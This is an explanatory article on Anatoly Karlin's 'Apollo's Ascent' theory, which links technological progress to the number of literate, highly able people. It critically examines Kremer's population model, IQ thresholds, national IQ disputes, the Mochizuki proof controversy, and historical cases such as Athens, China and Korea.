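# Anatoly Karlin's "Apollo's Ascent" theory of technological progress

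## What does "Apollo's Ascent" claim?

"Apollo's Ascent" is a theory of why science and technology advance quickly in some periods and slowly in others. The Russian essayist Anatoly Karlin proposed it in an essay that was online by November 2015. Karlin argues that each new discovery takes more intelligence than the last, so the pace of progress depends on how many literate people are clever enough to make the next one. He calls the combined capacity of those people "elite mindpower."

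The essay appeared on The Unz Review, an American website known for far-right and white nationalist writing. Karlin has a degree in political economy from Berkeley and, according to the podcaster Razib Khan (2025), long belonged to the right wing of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. He moved back to Russia, promoted Russian nationalism and cheered the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, then reversed many of these views. Much of what follows draws on *I'm not smart enough to understand this article on IQ* (Spahn, 2015), a post in an online discussion group in which a reader copied passages from the essay and added some arithmetic of his own.

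### Kremer's model of population and invention

Economists had already tied progress to the number of people alive. In 1993 Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from a peculiarity of ideas that economists call nonrivalry: one person's use of an invention takes nothing away from anybody else's. Devising a better plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. So if each person's chance of inventing something stays the same as the population grows, a population twice as large will come up with twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. In symbols:

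growth rate of A = g × p

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and g is research productivity, the average person's contribution to the growth of technology.

Kremer needs to assume only that people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas make up the same share of a large population as of a small one. That share can be however small, so the argument doesn't require everyone to be equally inventive.

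The model also has a Malthusian half, in which technology limits population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer writes output as A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is between 0 and 1. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls as population grows. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so each level of technology supports only one population size. A 1% improvement in technology raises that size by about 1/(1−α) percent. If landowners' share of output, 1−α, is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, the population rises by about 3%.

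Putting the halves together gives

growth rate of p = g × p / (1−α)

and this is a stranger result than it looks. Under ordinary exponential growth a population adds the same percentage every year. Here the percentage itself climbs: double the population and you double its growth rate. More people make more inventions, which feed more people. Kremer found that the pattern fits most of human history, though not the recent fall in population growth.

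Kremer also works through an amendment by another economist, Charles Jones, who in 1992 let the existing stock of technology affect the rate of invention:

growth rate of A = g × p / A^(1−φ)

When φ is 1, this is the original equation. When φ is below 1, as Jones thought more plausible, a constant population produces slower growth as technology accumulates, and steady growth requires a growing population. Jones's model includes this slowdown but gives no reason for it. Karlin's essay amounts to one possible explanation, that people able to make the next advance become scarcer as knowledge accumulates.

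### The IQ scale and its upper tail

How much scarcer depends on how intelligence varies among people. Karlin measures intelligence by IQ, which test designers scale so that a reference population has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. Scores approximately follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average (85 to 115) and about 95% within two (70 to 130).

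Half of the population scores above 100, about 16% above 115, about 2.3% above 130, and 0.13% above 145. Each 15-point step removes a larger fraction of the people who remain, leaving about a third of them at the first step, a seventh at the second and a seventeenth at the third. A modest rise in the ability that a discovery requires can therefore greatly reduce the number of people who could make it.

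### Karlin's two thresholds

Karlin attaches two IQ scores to each piece of knowledge. The mastery threshold is the IQ needed to learn and use it, and the discovery threshold is the IQ needed to be the first to discover it. The table below gives Karlin's figures for mathematics, as Spahn quotes them, and the number of people per million who would meet each threshold if IQ were normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

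| Mathematics | Mastery IQ | People per million above it | Discovery IQ | People per million above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuiting Pythagoras's theorem (ancient Egypt) | 90 | 747,500 | 120 | 91,200 |
| Proving Pythagoras's theorem (early ancient Greece) | 100 | 500,000 | 130 | 22,750 |
| Renaissance mathematics (about 1550) | 110 | 252,500 | 140 | 3,830 |
| Differential calculus (about 1650 onwards) | 120 | 91,200 | 150 | 429 |
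| Mid-20th-century mathematics (1950s) | 130 | 22,750 | 160 | 32 |
| Proving the Poincaré conjecture (2003) | 140 | 3,830 | 170 | 1.5 |
| Inter-universal Teichmüller theory (undated) | 150 | 429 | 180 | 0.05 |

Karlin calls these figures a rough "guesstimate", and their regular spacing suggests the same. Every row is ten points above the one before it, and the gap between mastery and discovery is always 30 points, or two standard deviations. It is doubtful that any evidence supports the numbers. But they illustrate Karlin's idea, and one can work out what would follow if they were about right.

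Because the gap is constant, the ratio of people who can understand a discovery to people who could have made it rises with the discovery's difficulty. About eight people can grasp Pythagoras's theorem intuitively for each person who could have come up with it. For calculus the ratio is over 200 to one, and for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, it is around 2,500 to one. So a society can have many people who understand its most advanced mathematics but almost nobody who can extend it.

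The last row of the table is Karlin's extreme case. Other mathematicians took several years to confirm Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. But in August 2012, the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted 512 pages online that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, using a theory that hardly anyone else could follow. Karlin comments that no one knows any longer whether Mochizuki is a universal genius or a lunatic.

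Checking a theory takes mastery, which Karlin puts at an IQ of 150. Spahn wrongly used a threshold of 180 to explain why so few people can check Mochizuki's work, calculating that one person in 20.7 million reaches it, or 338 people in a world of seven billion. On the same assumptions, about three million people are above 150. If Karlin's table is right, a lack of raw ability can't be what makes referees so hard to find. Years of specialised training and a willingness to spend them on a doubtful theory must matter far more, and the table includes neither.

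### From a head count to a count of discoverers

Karlin makes the argument in words and examples in the passages that Spahn quotes. One can reconstruct it as a formula:

rate of progress ∝ population × literate share × share above the discovery threshold

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) The formula is a reconstruction from the table and from Karlin's remarks on literacy. One simplification is that it treats literacy and ability as unrelated. In a society where the cleverest children were already the most likely to learn to read, teaching everybody else would add fewer discoverers than the formula implies.

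Karlin's model changes Kremer's equation less than it first appears to. Kremer's g is an average over everyone, inventive or not. Karlin in effect splits that average into how many people can read well enough to take part, how many of those are able enough, and how much each of them gets done. The main difference is that the able share changes over time. Discoveries raise the threshold for further discoveries, which shrinks the pool of people who can make them and slows progress. Kremer's loop, in which inventions feed more people who make more inventions, can operate at the same time and speed progress up. Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on which effect is larger.

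In a population of one million literate people, about 429 have an IQ above 150 and could, on Karlin's figures, have discovered calculus. If the easier discoveries run out and the next ones require an IQ of 160, only about 32 people qualify. This ten-point rise in the threshold shrinks the pool by a factor of about 13.5, and if each discoverer gets as much done as before, progress slows by the same factor.

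Progress can keep its old pace only if something makes up for the loss. The population could grow to 13.5 times its size. Literacy could spread if it had been low, but going from one literate person in ten to universal literacy multiplies the pool by ten, which is not quite enough. Or average ability could rise. If the whole curve moves up by ten points and keeps its shape, 160 is as far from the new average as 150 was from the old one, and the pool is back to 429. A ten-point rise in average IQ therefore has the same effect as a more than thirteenfold increase in population, which helps explain why Karlin hopes for so much from genetic enhancement.

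One can do the same calculation for real populations by applying the IQ scale to the whole world, as Spahn does. Karlin's discovery threshold rises from 150 for calculus to 160 for the mathematics of the 1950s. In the figures Kremer uses, world population grew by a factor of 4.6, from 545 million in 1650 to 2,516 million in 1950. For mathematics to advance at a steady pace, the spread of literacy and all other changes combined had to supply a further factor of about three, which seems modest for three centuries of schooling.

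The next step, from 160 to 170, shrinks the pool far more, by a factor of about 21, because the curve is so much thinner there. The population only slightly more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so rises in literacy and ability would have had to make up the remaining factor of about ten within a few decades. Taken literally, Karlin's numbers imply either a very large rise in one or both of these, or a severe slowdown at the frontier of mathematics in the second half of the twentieth century.

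### Literacy and the Chinese script

The literate share in the formula is smaller than the share of people who have been to school, because it counts only those who read and write well enough to learn new subjects from texts and to add to them. Karlin argues that some writing systems spread this functional literacy better than others. His main example is China, which was historically one of the most schooled societies in the world, but where much of the literacy was limited to the vocabulary of a person's own trade. He illustrates this with "fish literacy". A fishmonger's son might know the characters for different kinds of fish, but he could not use this knowledge to advance a science, or even to read a pamphlet on how to do better in his trade, of the sort that was becoming common in England as early as the 17th century.

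The likely reasoning is that a child who can sound out the names of fish in an alphabet can try to read any other word, while learning fifty characters is little help in reading others. Karlin concludes that the Chinese script, which spread across East Asia, held back the region's creative potential. He suggests that China had such a script because of historical accident, as with the QWERTY keyboard, or "even genetic reasons", but offers no evidence for the genetic explanation in the passage.

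Kremer faced much the same puzzle, because in his model more people means more invention, yet some populous countries invented little. His answer was that research productivity may rise with income, since it seems to be low in poor, crowded places such as China and India. The effect of extra people would then be ambiguous, because crowding lowers income, which reduces each person's chance of inventing something. But Kremer calculated that a random increase in population would reduce total invention only if that chance rose faster than the cube of income.

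Poverty and script are rival explanations of the same fact, and a story about a fishmonger's son can't show which is right. One would want to know what share of people in China and in Europe could read an unfamiliar text, and whether any difference remained between equally rich places. The story also doesn't separate the effect of the script from the effect of schooling, since an English boy who left school after a few months would not have read many pamphlets either.

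### A single pool after 1800

Karlin's other historical claim, which affects which people belong in the count, is that the world first "globalized intellectually" after 1800. Earlier contacts, such as the Jesuit missions to Qing China, were exceptional. As late as the 18th century, European and Japanese mathematicians were solving many of the same problems without knowing of each other's results.

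This example fits poorly with what Karlin says about writing. Japan had adopted Chinese characters, and if the script were such a handicap, one would not expect Japanese mathematicians to be solving the problems Europeans were working on. Karlin could fairly reply that a difficult script reduces the number of people who get as far as mathematics without stopping the few who do. But that makes the handicap a matter of degree, and Karlin does not quantify it.

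Isolation slows progress because societies duplicate each other's discoveries. If two isolated societies of equal size each prove the same theorem, they have used the talent needed for two discoveries to produce one. Once they are in contact, one proof is enough for both, and the other mathematician can work on the next problem. Isolation also wastes the talent of very able people, since a person with an IQ of 170 who has never seen the most recent work will at best rediscover what somebody elsewhere already knows.

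Kremer similarly argues that Belgium is rich without having invented much because it can use what people elsewhere invent, so the population that matters for its technology is far larger than its own. The economist Simon Kuznets, whom Kremer cites, argued that a larger population also makes each researcher more productive, through closer intellectual contact and greater specialisation. If Kuznets was right, connecting the world's scholars made each of them more productive as well as increasing the number who could share ideas. But the world can gain from connecting its scholars only once. After every literate society is connected and nearly everyone in those societies can read, only a larger population or greater ability can offset a further rise in the discovery threshold.

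## Are the ability thresholds well founded?

Karlin's theory makes three assumptions about intelligence. The weakest is that extra ability keeps helping people make discoveries even at the top of the range. A much stronger one is that each discovery has a minimum IQ, below which nobody could have made it. The third, needed to apply the theory to history, is that an IQ of 150 means the same thing in 1650 as today, and in Japan as in England.

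### Ability at the very top

Psychologists also have a "threshold hypothesis", but it is nearly the opposite of Karlin's. It holds that above an IQ of about 120, further ability makes no difference to what people achieve. If that were true, a society would gain nothing from having people at 160 instead of 130, and Karlin's theory would fail.

The main evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests are too easy to tell very able children apart, because their scores pile up near the maximum. So Stanley gave the SAT, a university entrance exam for students four or five years older, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had scored in the top 3% on such a test. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five groups with more than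 5,000 members in total, whom researchers plan to follow for 50 years. Of those who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal half of the SAT (the top 1 in 200), 30% went on to earn doctorates, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000).

In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) studied an independent sample of equally high scorers identified by Duke University. The table compares their results with later SMPY follow-ups.

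| Group | People | Doctorate | Patent | Tenure at a research university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | | 1–2% | about 1% | |
| SMPY, top 1 in 100, aged about 50 | 1,650 | 33% | 8% | 4.1% |
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000, aged 38 | 320 | 44% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000, aged 40 | 259 | 37% | 9% | 4.3% |

The SMPY rows show a clear rise within the top 1%. The Duke group did far better than the general public but hardly better than SMPY's top 1 in 100, although its members were about ten years younger and had had less time to earn patents.

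*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) reports on 1,586 people from the top 1% of ability, whom researchers followed for more than 25 years. At each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the SAT score from age 13. This partly answers the objection that high scorers achieve more only because they get into better programmes and benefit from the degree. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), a review by Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues, adds that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, while the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts their field. So some people with the ability for mathematics will work in other fields.

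A reader of Steve Stewart-Williams's essay *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one SMPY study had skipped grades, taken university courses early or accelerated their schooling in some other way. They therefore had much more than talent in their favour, which makes the comparison with the general public hard to interpret. Comparisons within SMPY are less affected, unless the highest scorers also got the most help, which is quite possible.

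On balance, the mild assumption seems right: more ability improves the odds, even within the top 1%. But the same figures don't support a high minimum. If 1% of Americans hold a patent and 8% of the top 1% do, then about 92% of patent holders come from outside the top 1%. Most patents are minor, though, and not comparable to calculus.

### From better odds to a minimum score

The closest thing to direct evidence for minimum scores is *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010), by Stephen Hsu and James Schombert. They used five years of University of Oregon student records to see which physics and mathematics students averaged above 3.5 out of 4 in their advanced courses, roughly what a graduate school would want. Students who scored below about 600 on the mathematical half of the SAT were very unlikely to reach that average. In a companion paper, *Data Mining the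 University* (2010), they report that no student below about 600 did, which they call "at least modest evidence" for a minimum.

The evidence for a threshold is modest, because a gradual decline in the chance of success can look like a sharp cutoff when few students have low scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 students below the line had taken these courses and all had missed the target. Their true chance of success could still have been as high as 10%, since at that rate 30 failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time. *Data Mining the University* also contains a model with no minimum, in which grades depend on the sum of ability and work ethic. Even in that model, a student in the top tenth for work ethic is unlikely to succeed with a score below 600.

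The threshold also depends on how it is defined. Successes begin at scores of around 600, the 75th percentile of people who take the SAT, but the chance of success seems to pass 50% only well above 700, and 750 is about the 98th percentile. On an IQ-type scale with the test takers' average set at 100, those percentiles are about 110 and 131. The threshold for the same courses is therefore about 110 if it means the lowest score at which anybody succeeds, and perhaps 130 if it means the score at which success becomes likely, a difference of two rows in Karlin's table.

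All this evidence is about mastering known material, such as passing a course, which is a different task from discovering a new theorem. The Oregon records contain no information about the 30-point gap that Karlin puts between the two.

Discovery presumably takes other qualities besides intelligence. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gilles Gignac (2025) simulated a population with realistic correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 22,750 people per million are at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence, but fewer than 85 per million are that far above average in all three traits. If discoverers need all three, they are over 250 times rarer than people who meet the intelligence cutoff alone. It isn't obvious that they do, since Newton, who had a severe breakdown in 1693, might well have fallen short on emotional stability.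 And if unusual persistence can make up for a somewhat lower IQ, a discovery has no single minimum score, because various combinations of traits might be enough.

### What a score of 170 means

Even if minimum scores existed, tests could hardly locate them at the levels Karlin proposes. A test publisher sets the scale by giving the test to a sample of the public and ranking the results. The sample for the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used tests, was 2,200 people. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 scores above 160, so only about one sample of that size in 14 would be expected to include such a person. To find one person above 170, the publisher would have to test about 650,000 people. Tests also have few questions hard enough to separate people at this level, so one careless mistake can lower a score by several points. The Wechsler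 scale stops at 160, and scores of 170 or 180 are extrapolated from the normal curve.

Even when the rarity of an ability level is known, the IQ assigned to it depends on the scale. The top 1 in 10,000 begins at an IQ of about 156 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. Makel and colleagues describe people of that rarity as having IQs of 160 or more, which matches a scale with a standard deviation of 16.

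A deeper problem is that IQ is a ranking. Test publishers convert ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, so the step from 160 to 170 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 100 to 110. The ten-point rise in Karlin's thresholds from each row to the next therefore doesn't show that mathematics became harder at a steady rate.

The counts are also extremely sensitive to small errors. Here is the number of people above 160 under slightly different assumptions about the population:

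| Average IQ | Standard deviation | People per million above 160 | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 32 | |
| 105 | 15 | 123 | 3.9 times as many |
| 95 | 15 | 7.4 | 4.3 times fewer |
| 100 | 14 | 9.1 | 3.5 times fewer |
| 95 | 14 | 1.7 | 18 times fewer |

Reasonable estimates of a country's average can differ by well over five points, and hardly anyone would notice a one-point error in a standard deviation. Together, a five-point change in the average and a one-point change in the standard deviation change the pool by a factor of 18.

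These multipliers assume a hard cut-off, and they would be much smaller if the chance of making a discovery rose gently with IQ. In the SMPY figures, the patent rate roughly doubles between the top 1 in 100 (whose average IQ would be about 140 on a normal curve) and the top 1 in 10,000 (about 159). If the chance of making a discovery doubled every 20 points throughout the population, raising the average by five points would produce about 19% more discoverers, compared with nearly four times as many under the hard cut-off.

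The chance of inventing something like calculus surely rises faster with IQ than the chance of getting a patent. If it rose tenfold with every ten points, the same five-point increase would roughly triple the number of discoverers, which is close to the hard-threshold result. Karlin's theory could therefore work without minimum scores if the chance of discovery rose steeply enough with IQ, but nobody has measured how steeply it rises for discoveries of this kind.

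### Other centuries and other countries

Nobody took an IQ test in ancient Egypt or in Newton's England, so any average for those places is a guess. The Flynn effect, the rise in average scores over the 20th century, shows how bad such guesses can be. In many countries scores rose by about three points a decade, and publishers kept resetting the average to 100. Extending that trend backwards would give the average person in 1900 a score in the low 60s by today's standards, and the average person in 1650 a score below zero. The trend can't have gone on that long. It is also hard to believe that most people in 1900 were intellectually disabled, which suggests that a good part of the rise was in something narrower than general intelligence, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles.

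James Flynn saw that the effect named after him makes it hard to count geniuses by IQ. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he reported that Dutch 18-year-olds had gained about 20 points on the same reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. If discoveries required an IQ of at least 150, a real gain of that size would multiply the number of potential discoverers by 53. Flynn argued that the Netherlands should have had a cultural renaissance too great to overlook, but he found no sign of one.

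A defender of Karlin could reply that the IQ gains might have been concentrated among low scorers, as they were in some countries, so that the top of the range barely changed. They could also reply that the gains might not have been in the kind of ability that discovery requires. Either could be true, but if the second is, equal scores in different decades can represent different abilities, and a single IQ scale can't give the thresholds for everything from building the pyramids to proving the Poincaré conjecture.

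Comparisons between countries are even more contentious. The best-known figures come from the British psychologist Richard Lynn. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen gave average IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest from countries they considered similar. Some of the test results were also of very poor quality. Their figure of 59 for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain.

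In *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans*, Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) objected that Lynn had chosen samples unsystematically and left out many with higher scores. Lynn and Vanhanen had put the region's average below 70, while Wicherts and his colleagues got about 82 relative to British norms. Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied in the same year that many of the added samples were of educated elites, and that representative samples gave an average of 68. Defenders of the national figures also point out that they correlate at about 0.9 with results in international school tests, which is a fair argument that the figures aren't noise. But school tests depend heavily on schooling, and the correlation can be high even if many of the figures are far too high or too low, as long as the errors are mostly in the same direction in the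 same places.

The average IQ level matters a great deal for Karlin's purposes. With a threshold of 160, an average of 82 gives a calculated pool about 230 times as large as an average of 68. The passages that Spahn quotes contain no national IQ figures, so these faults can't simply be blamed on Karlin, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to compare countries.

These scores don't show why countries differ. The Flynn effect was far too fast to be genetic, so environment alone can move a national average by as much as 20 points. Genes explain part of the variation in IQ within a country, but that doesn't show that they explain the differences between countries. If the same mixture of seeds is planted in rich soil and in poor soil, genes may account for the differences within each plot while the soil accounts for the whole difference between them. Karlin's formula uses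 only the number of able people, so it doesn't depend on the cause of their ability.

### The proof at the top of the table

Karlin assigns his highest discovery threshold, 180, to Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), whose standing has changed since Karlin wrote. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) describes how two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, reported that year what Stix called a "serious, unfixable gap" in Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture.

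James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, describes the problem in the comments under the mathematician Peter Woit's post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025). He says the argument treats a particular collection of prime numbers as if it were all the primes. Mochizuki gives the two sides different labels to keep them apart, and when Scholze and Stix remove the labels, a contradiction appears immediately. Boyd compares the labelling to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither reports an error.

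Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix simplified the theory so much that they removed its essential algorithms. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, attributes the criticism to mathematical misunderstandings. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are wrong to think it can't be repaired, and that Joshi's own work repairs it. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this, and the experts Woit asked were all pessimistic about it.

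In 2026 the dispute moved to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In April, Mochizuki published outline code for part of the disputed argument in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). Project LANA, a separate team at ZEN University in Japan, has been working on the theory too. In July the team was still suspending judgment, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of its members could not see how one crucial result, Corollary 3.12, follows from the theorem before it, and the team would not say whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding.

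A complete proof in Lean would settle the matter in Mochizuki's favour. Failure to produce one would be much less conclusive, because Mochizuki could always blame the people who tried, as Timothy Chow notes in a comment on Woit's post.

In 2015 Karlin could reasonably wonder whether Mochizuki was simply "so far ahead of everyone else". Other specialists have since studied the papers, and most think the proof fails. If they are right, the discovery to which Karlin gave his highest threshold has not been made.

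## Does the number of very able people explain the history of discovery?

The historical record gives some support to the simplest part of Karlin's theory, that more people make more discoveries. Michael Kremer tested that idea in a 1993 paper, first on the whole world and then on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another, but neither test measured ability.

### World population since the Stone Age

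If more people produce more inventions, and inventions allow the population to grow, then population should grow faster the larger it is. Kremer tested this with estimates of world population for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth a year, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of estimates gave broadly similar results.

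That 92% depends heavily on the 20th century, when both population and growth were far higher than ever before. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%. The relationship has also broken down since. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve to predict an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke, according to the foundation Open Philanthropy. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to people having fewer children once they are rich enough.

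One of Kremer's side calculations bears on Karlin's addition to the model. If discoveries keep getting harder, doubling the population should less than double its growth rate. For example, if each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, growth would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population. Kremer estimated the power from the data and got values between 0.9 and 1.4. So there is no clear sign that rising difficulty slowed progress before modern times, and literacy can't have offset it for most of that period, because hardly anyone could read. However, Kremer warns that these estimates are imprecise, and closer contact between larger populations could have hidden the effect.

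The bigger worry is Kremer's data, which from 10,000 BC onwards came mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that many of the atlas's early figures are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures anyway. They preferred their total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected.

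Kremer had partly anticipated this. His model needs a growth rate that rises over time, so any figures that McEvedy and Jones had smoothed by assuming ordinary exponential growth, which has a constant rate, would count against it. Their habit of guessing a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had is harder to excuse. Kremer treats population as a sign of technology, and McEvedy and Jones had already assumed that the two were connected when they made those guesses.

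In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Seven of Kremer's 37 periods begin in that span. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. A commenter objected that a model with separate jumps has more adjustable parts, so it ought to fit better whether or not it is true. The commenter added that growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, when the data are better. Both points are fair, but they don't make the early figures any more reliable. The result of the first test is compatible with Kremer's model but is only weak evidence for it.

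### Regions cut off by the sea

The second test depends much less on the atlas. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer assumed that these regions started with similar technology and populations in proportion to their land. The larger regions should then have been more technologically advanced by 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact with the Americas.

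| Region | Land (thousand km²) | People around 1500 | People per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84,000 | 407 million | 485 |
| Americas | 38,400 | 14 million | 36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7,700 | 200,000 | 2.6 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 1.8 to 7.4 |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | none | none |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four regions that remained inhabited can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

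Those odds compare Kremer's model only with pure luck. Large landmasses have other advantages, such as more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and these would produce the same ranking. Tasmania is also weak evidence for a theory about genius. Its people once made bone tools and then stopped, but making bone tools doesn't take exceptional ability. A small group can lose a skill when the few people who have it die before teaching anyone, so population size could explain the loss without rare ability playing any part.

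### Classical Athens

Ancient Greece is the obvious problem for anyone who explains discovery by numbers of people. Pseudoerasmus' *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece* (2015) quotes an estimate of 3 to 3.5 million for its population in the fourth century BC. Karlin's discovery threshold for proving Pythagoras's theorem is an IQ of 130. If one Greek in ten could read and the average IQ was 100, about 6,800 literate Greeks were above that threshold, which seems plenty.

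But by the same calculation, other places should have done better. Kremer's figures give China 42 million people in 200 BC, 14 times as many as Greece. If the two had the same literacy rate, Greece would have needed an average IQ of about 123 to match China's pool of people above 130. Francis Galton drew a similar conclusion in 1869, arguing that the ancient Athenians had been far abler than the British of his day. He inferred their ability from the number of eminent Athenians, so we can't then use that ability to explain their achievements.

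Literacy is a better candidate. *The Coming Classics Revolution* (2016) describes the classicist Eric Havelock's controversial claim that the Greek alphabet made abstract thought and science possible by moving people away from a culture of speech and memory. Karlin says something similar about the Chinese script. If average ability was equal, Greece would have needed more than 14 times China's literacy rate to have more very able, literate people, which isn't impossible if few Chinese could read. But Sparta had the alphabet too, and produced almost no science or philosophy.

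Timing is a further difficulty. The historian Josiah Ober points out that Greek geography hardly changed over the centuries in which the economy rose and fell, so geography can't explain the timing. The alphabet can't explain it either, because Greeks kept using it long after the great period ended. Politics, trade and the chance of earning a living as a teacher or thinker did change. Athens also drew talent from elsewhere (Aristotle came from Stagira, in the north), so its own population understates the pool of talent available to it. Its success may also have been partly luck, since there were hundreds of Greek city-states and people remember the one that did best.

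Karlin has dealt with a similar puzzle, the late rise of Northern Europe. In *Northern Europe's Late Development as Argument Against Race Differences in IQ*, a post defending the idea that races differ in intelligence, Karlin says that poor farming kept towns small and literacy low there until about the middle of the second millennium. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the post's larger argument. If poor farming and low literacy can hold back an able population for thousands of years, we can't infer a population's ability from its late development. Karlin also says in the post that literacy was zero in much of sub-Saharan Africa until the 19th century.

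A reader of the post raised a harder case, arguing that Greece far outdid Italy in antiquity and Italy far outdid Greece in the Middle Ages, although their climates were similar. Other readers defended Roman engineering and blamed the Greek decline on wars. Whoever is right, the theory can explain the reversal only if literacy or ability moved in opposite directions in the two countries, and someone would have to show that this happened.

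### China and the two Koreas

China is less of a problem for the theory than it first seems. In Kremer's figures, it had 2.4 times as many people as Europe in 1100, when it was probably the most inventive place in the world. By 1750 the ratio had fallen to 1.6. If ability was equal, Europe would have had the larger pool of potential discoverers once its functional literacy was more than 1.6 times China's, which is easy to believe after two or three centuries of printing and schooling in Europe.

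Literacy could explain why Europe overtook China, but not why Britain industrialised before France, which had several times as many people and access to the same books. The machines that started the Industrial Revolution didn't require the latest mathematics. Skilled craftsmen built most of them, and it is hard to see why a spinning machine would have a higher discovery threshold than the astronomical clocks Chinese engineers had built centuries earlier.

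In the McKinsey interview *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, an author offers an institutional explanation. China was technologically advanced under the Song dynasty (960–1279), but many of its innovations served the state, such as soil maps that officials used to predict tax revenue. Europe had many competing states, and a ruler who blocked a useful invention risked losing it to a neighbour. The interviewee also describes the unified Chinese script as a tool of government, because it helped officials keep track of the population. If so, there was a good reason to keep the script, and it need not have been the historical accident that Karlin suggests.

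Korea comes closer to an experiment. It was one territory until 1945, so its two halves began with the same language, alphabet and, as far as anyone knows, average ability. South Korea now has about twice as many people as the North, but the Bank of Korea estimates that its income per head is around 30 times as high. South Korea is also a world leader in making memory chips, while the North isn't a leader in any civilian technology. Hunger has probably harmed the development of many North Korean children, but the South had pulled ahead well before the 1990s famine.

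Karlin's theory can accommodate North Korea by treating it as isolated, but that isolation is itself a political decision. In fairness, the theory is mainly about how fast the world's technological frontier moves, and South Korea grew rich largely by adopting what others had invented. Kremer accepts that his own model is limited in comparisons between countries or over short periods, where differences in how much each person gets done can easily outweigh differences in population. He thinks economic and political institutions are critical to those differences in productivity.

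### Mokyr's account

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has developed the main alternative in books such as *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history people had techniques without explanations. Brewers made beer without knowing about yeast, and once they had tried the obvious variations they had little idea what to try next, so progress petered out. From the 18th century, people increasingly used explanations to develop new techniques, while new techniques and instruments gave scientists more to explain.

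This required people who thought that studying nature could make life better. Big Think's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations* notes that Francis Bacon argued for this in the early 17th century, about 200 years before the idea had its full effect. Mokyr describes how the belief spread through a small European elite who exchanged results by letter and competed for reputation. Europe's political divisions protected them, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another country and keep publishing. In China, a clever young man's best prospect was the civil service examinations, which rewarded mastery of the classics.

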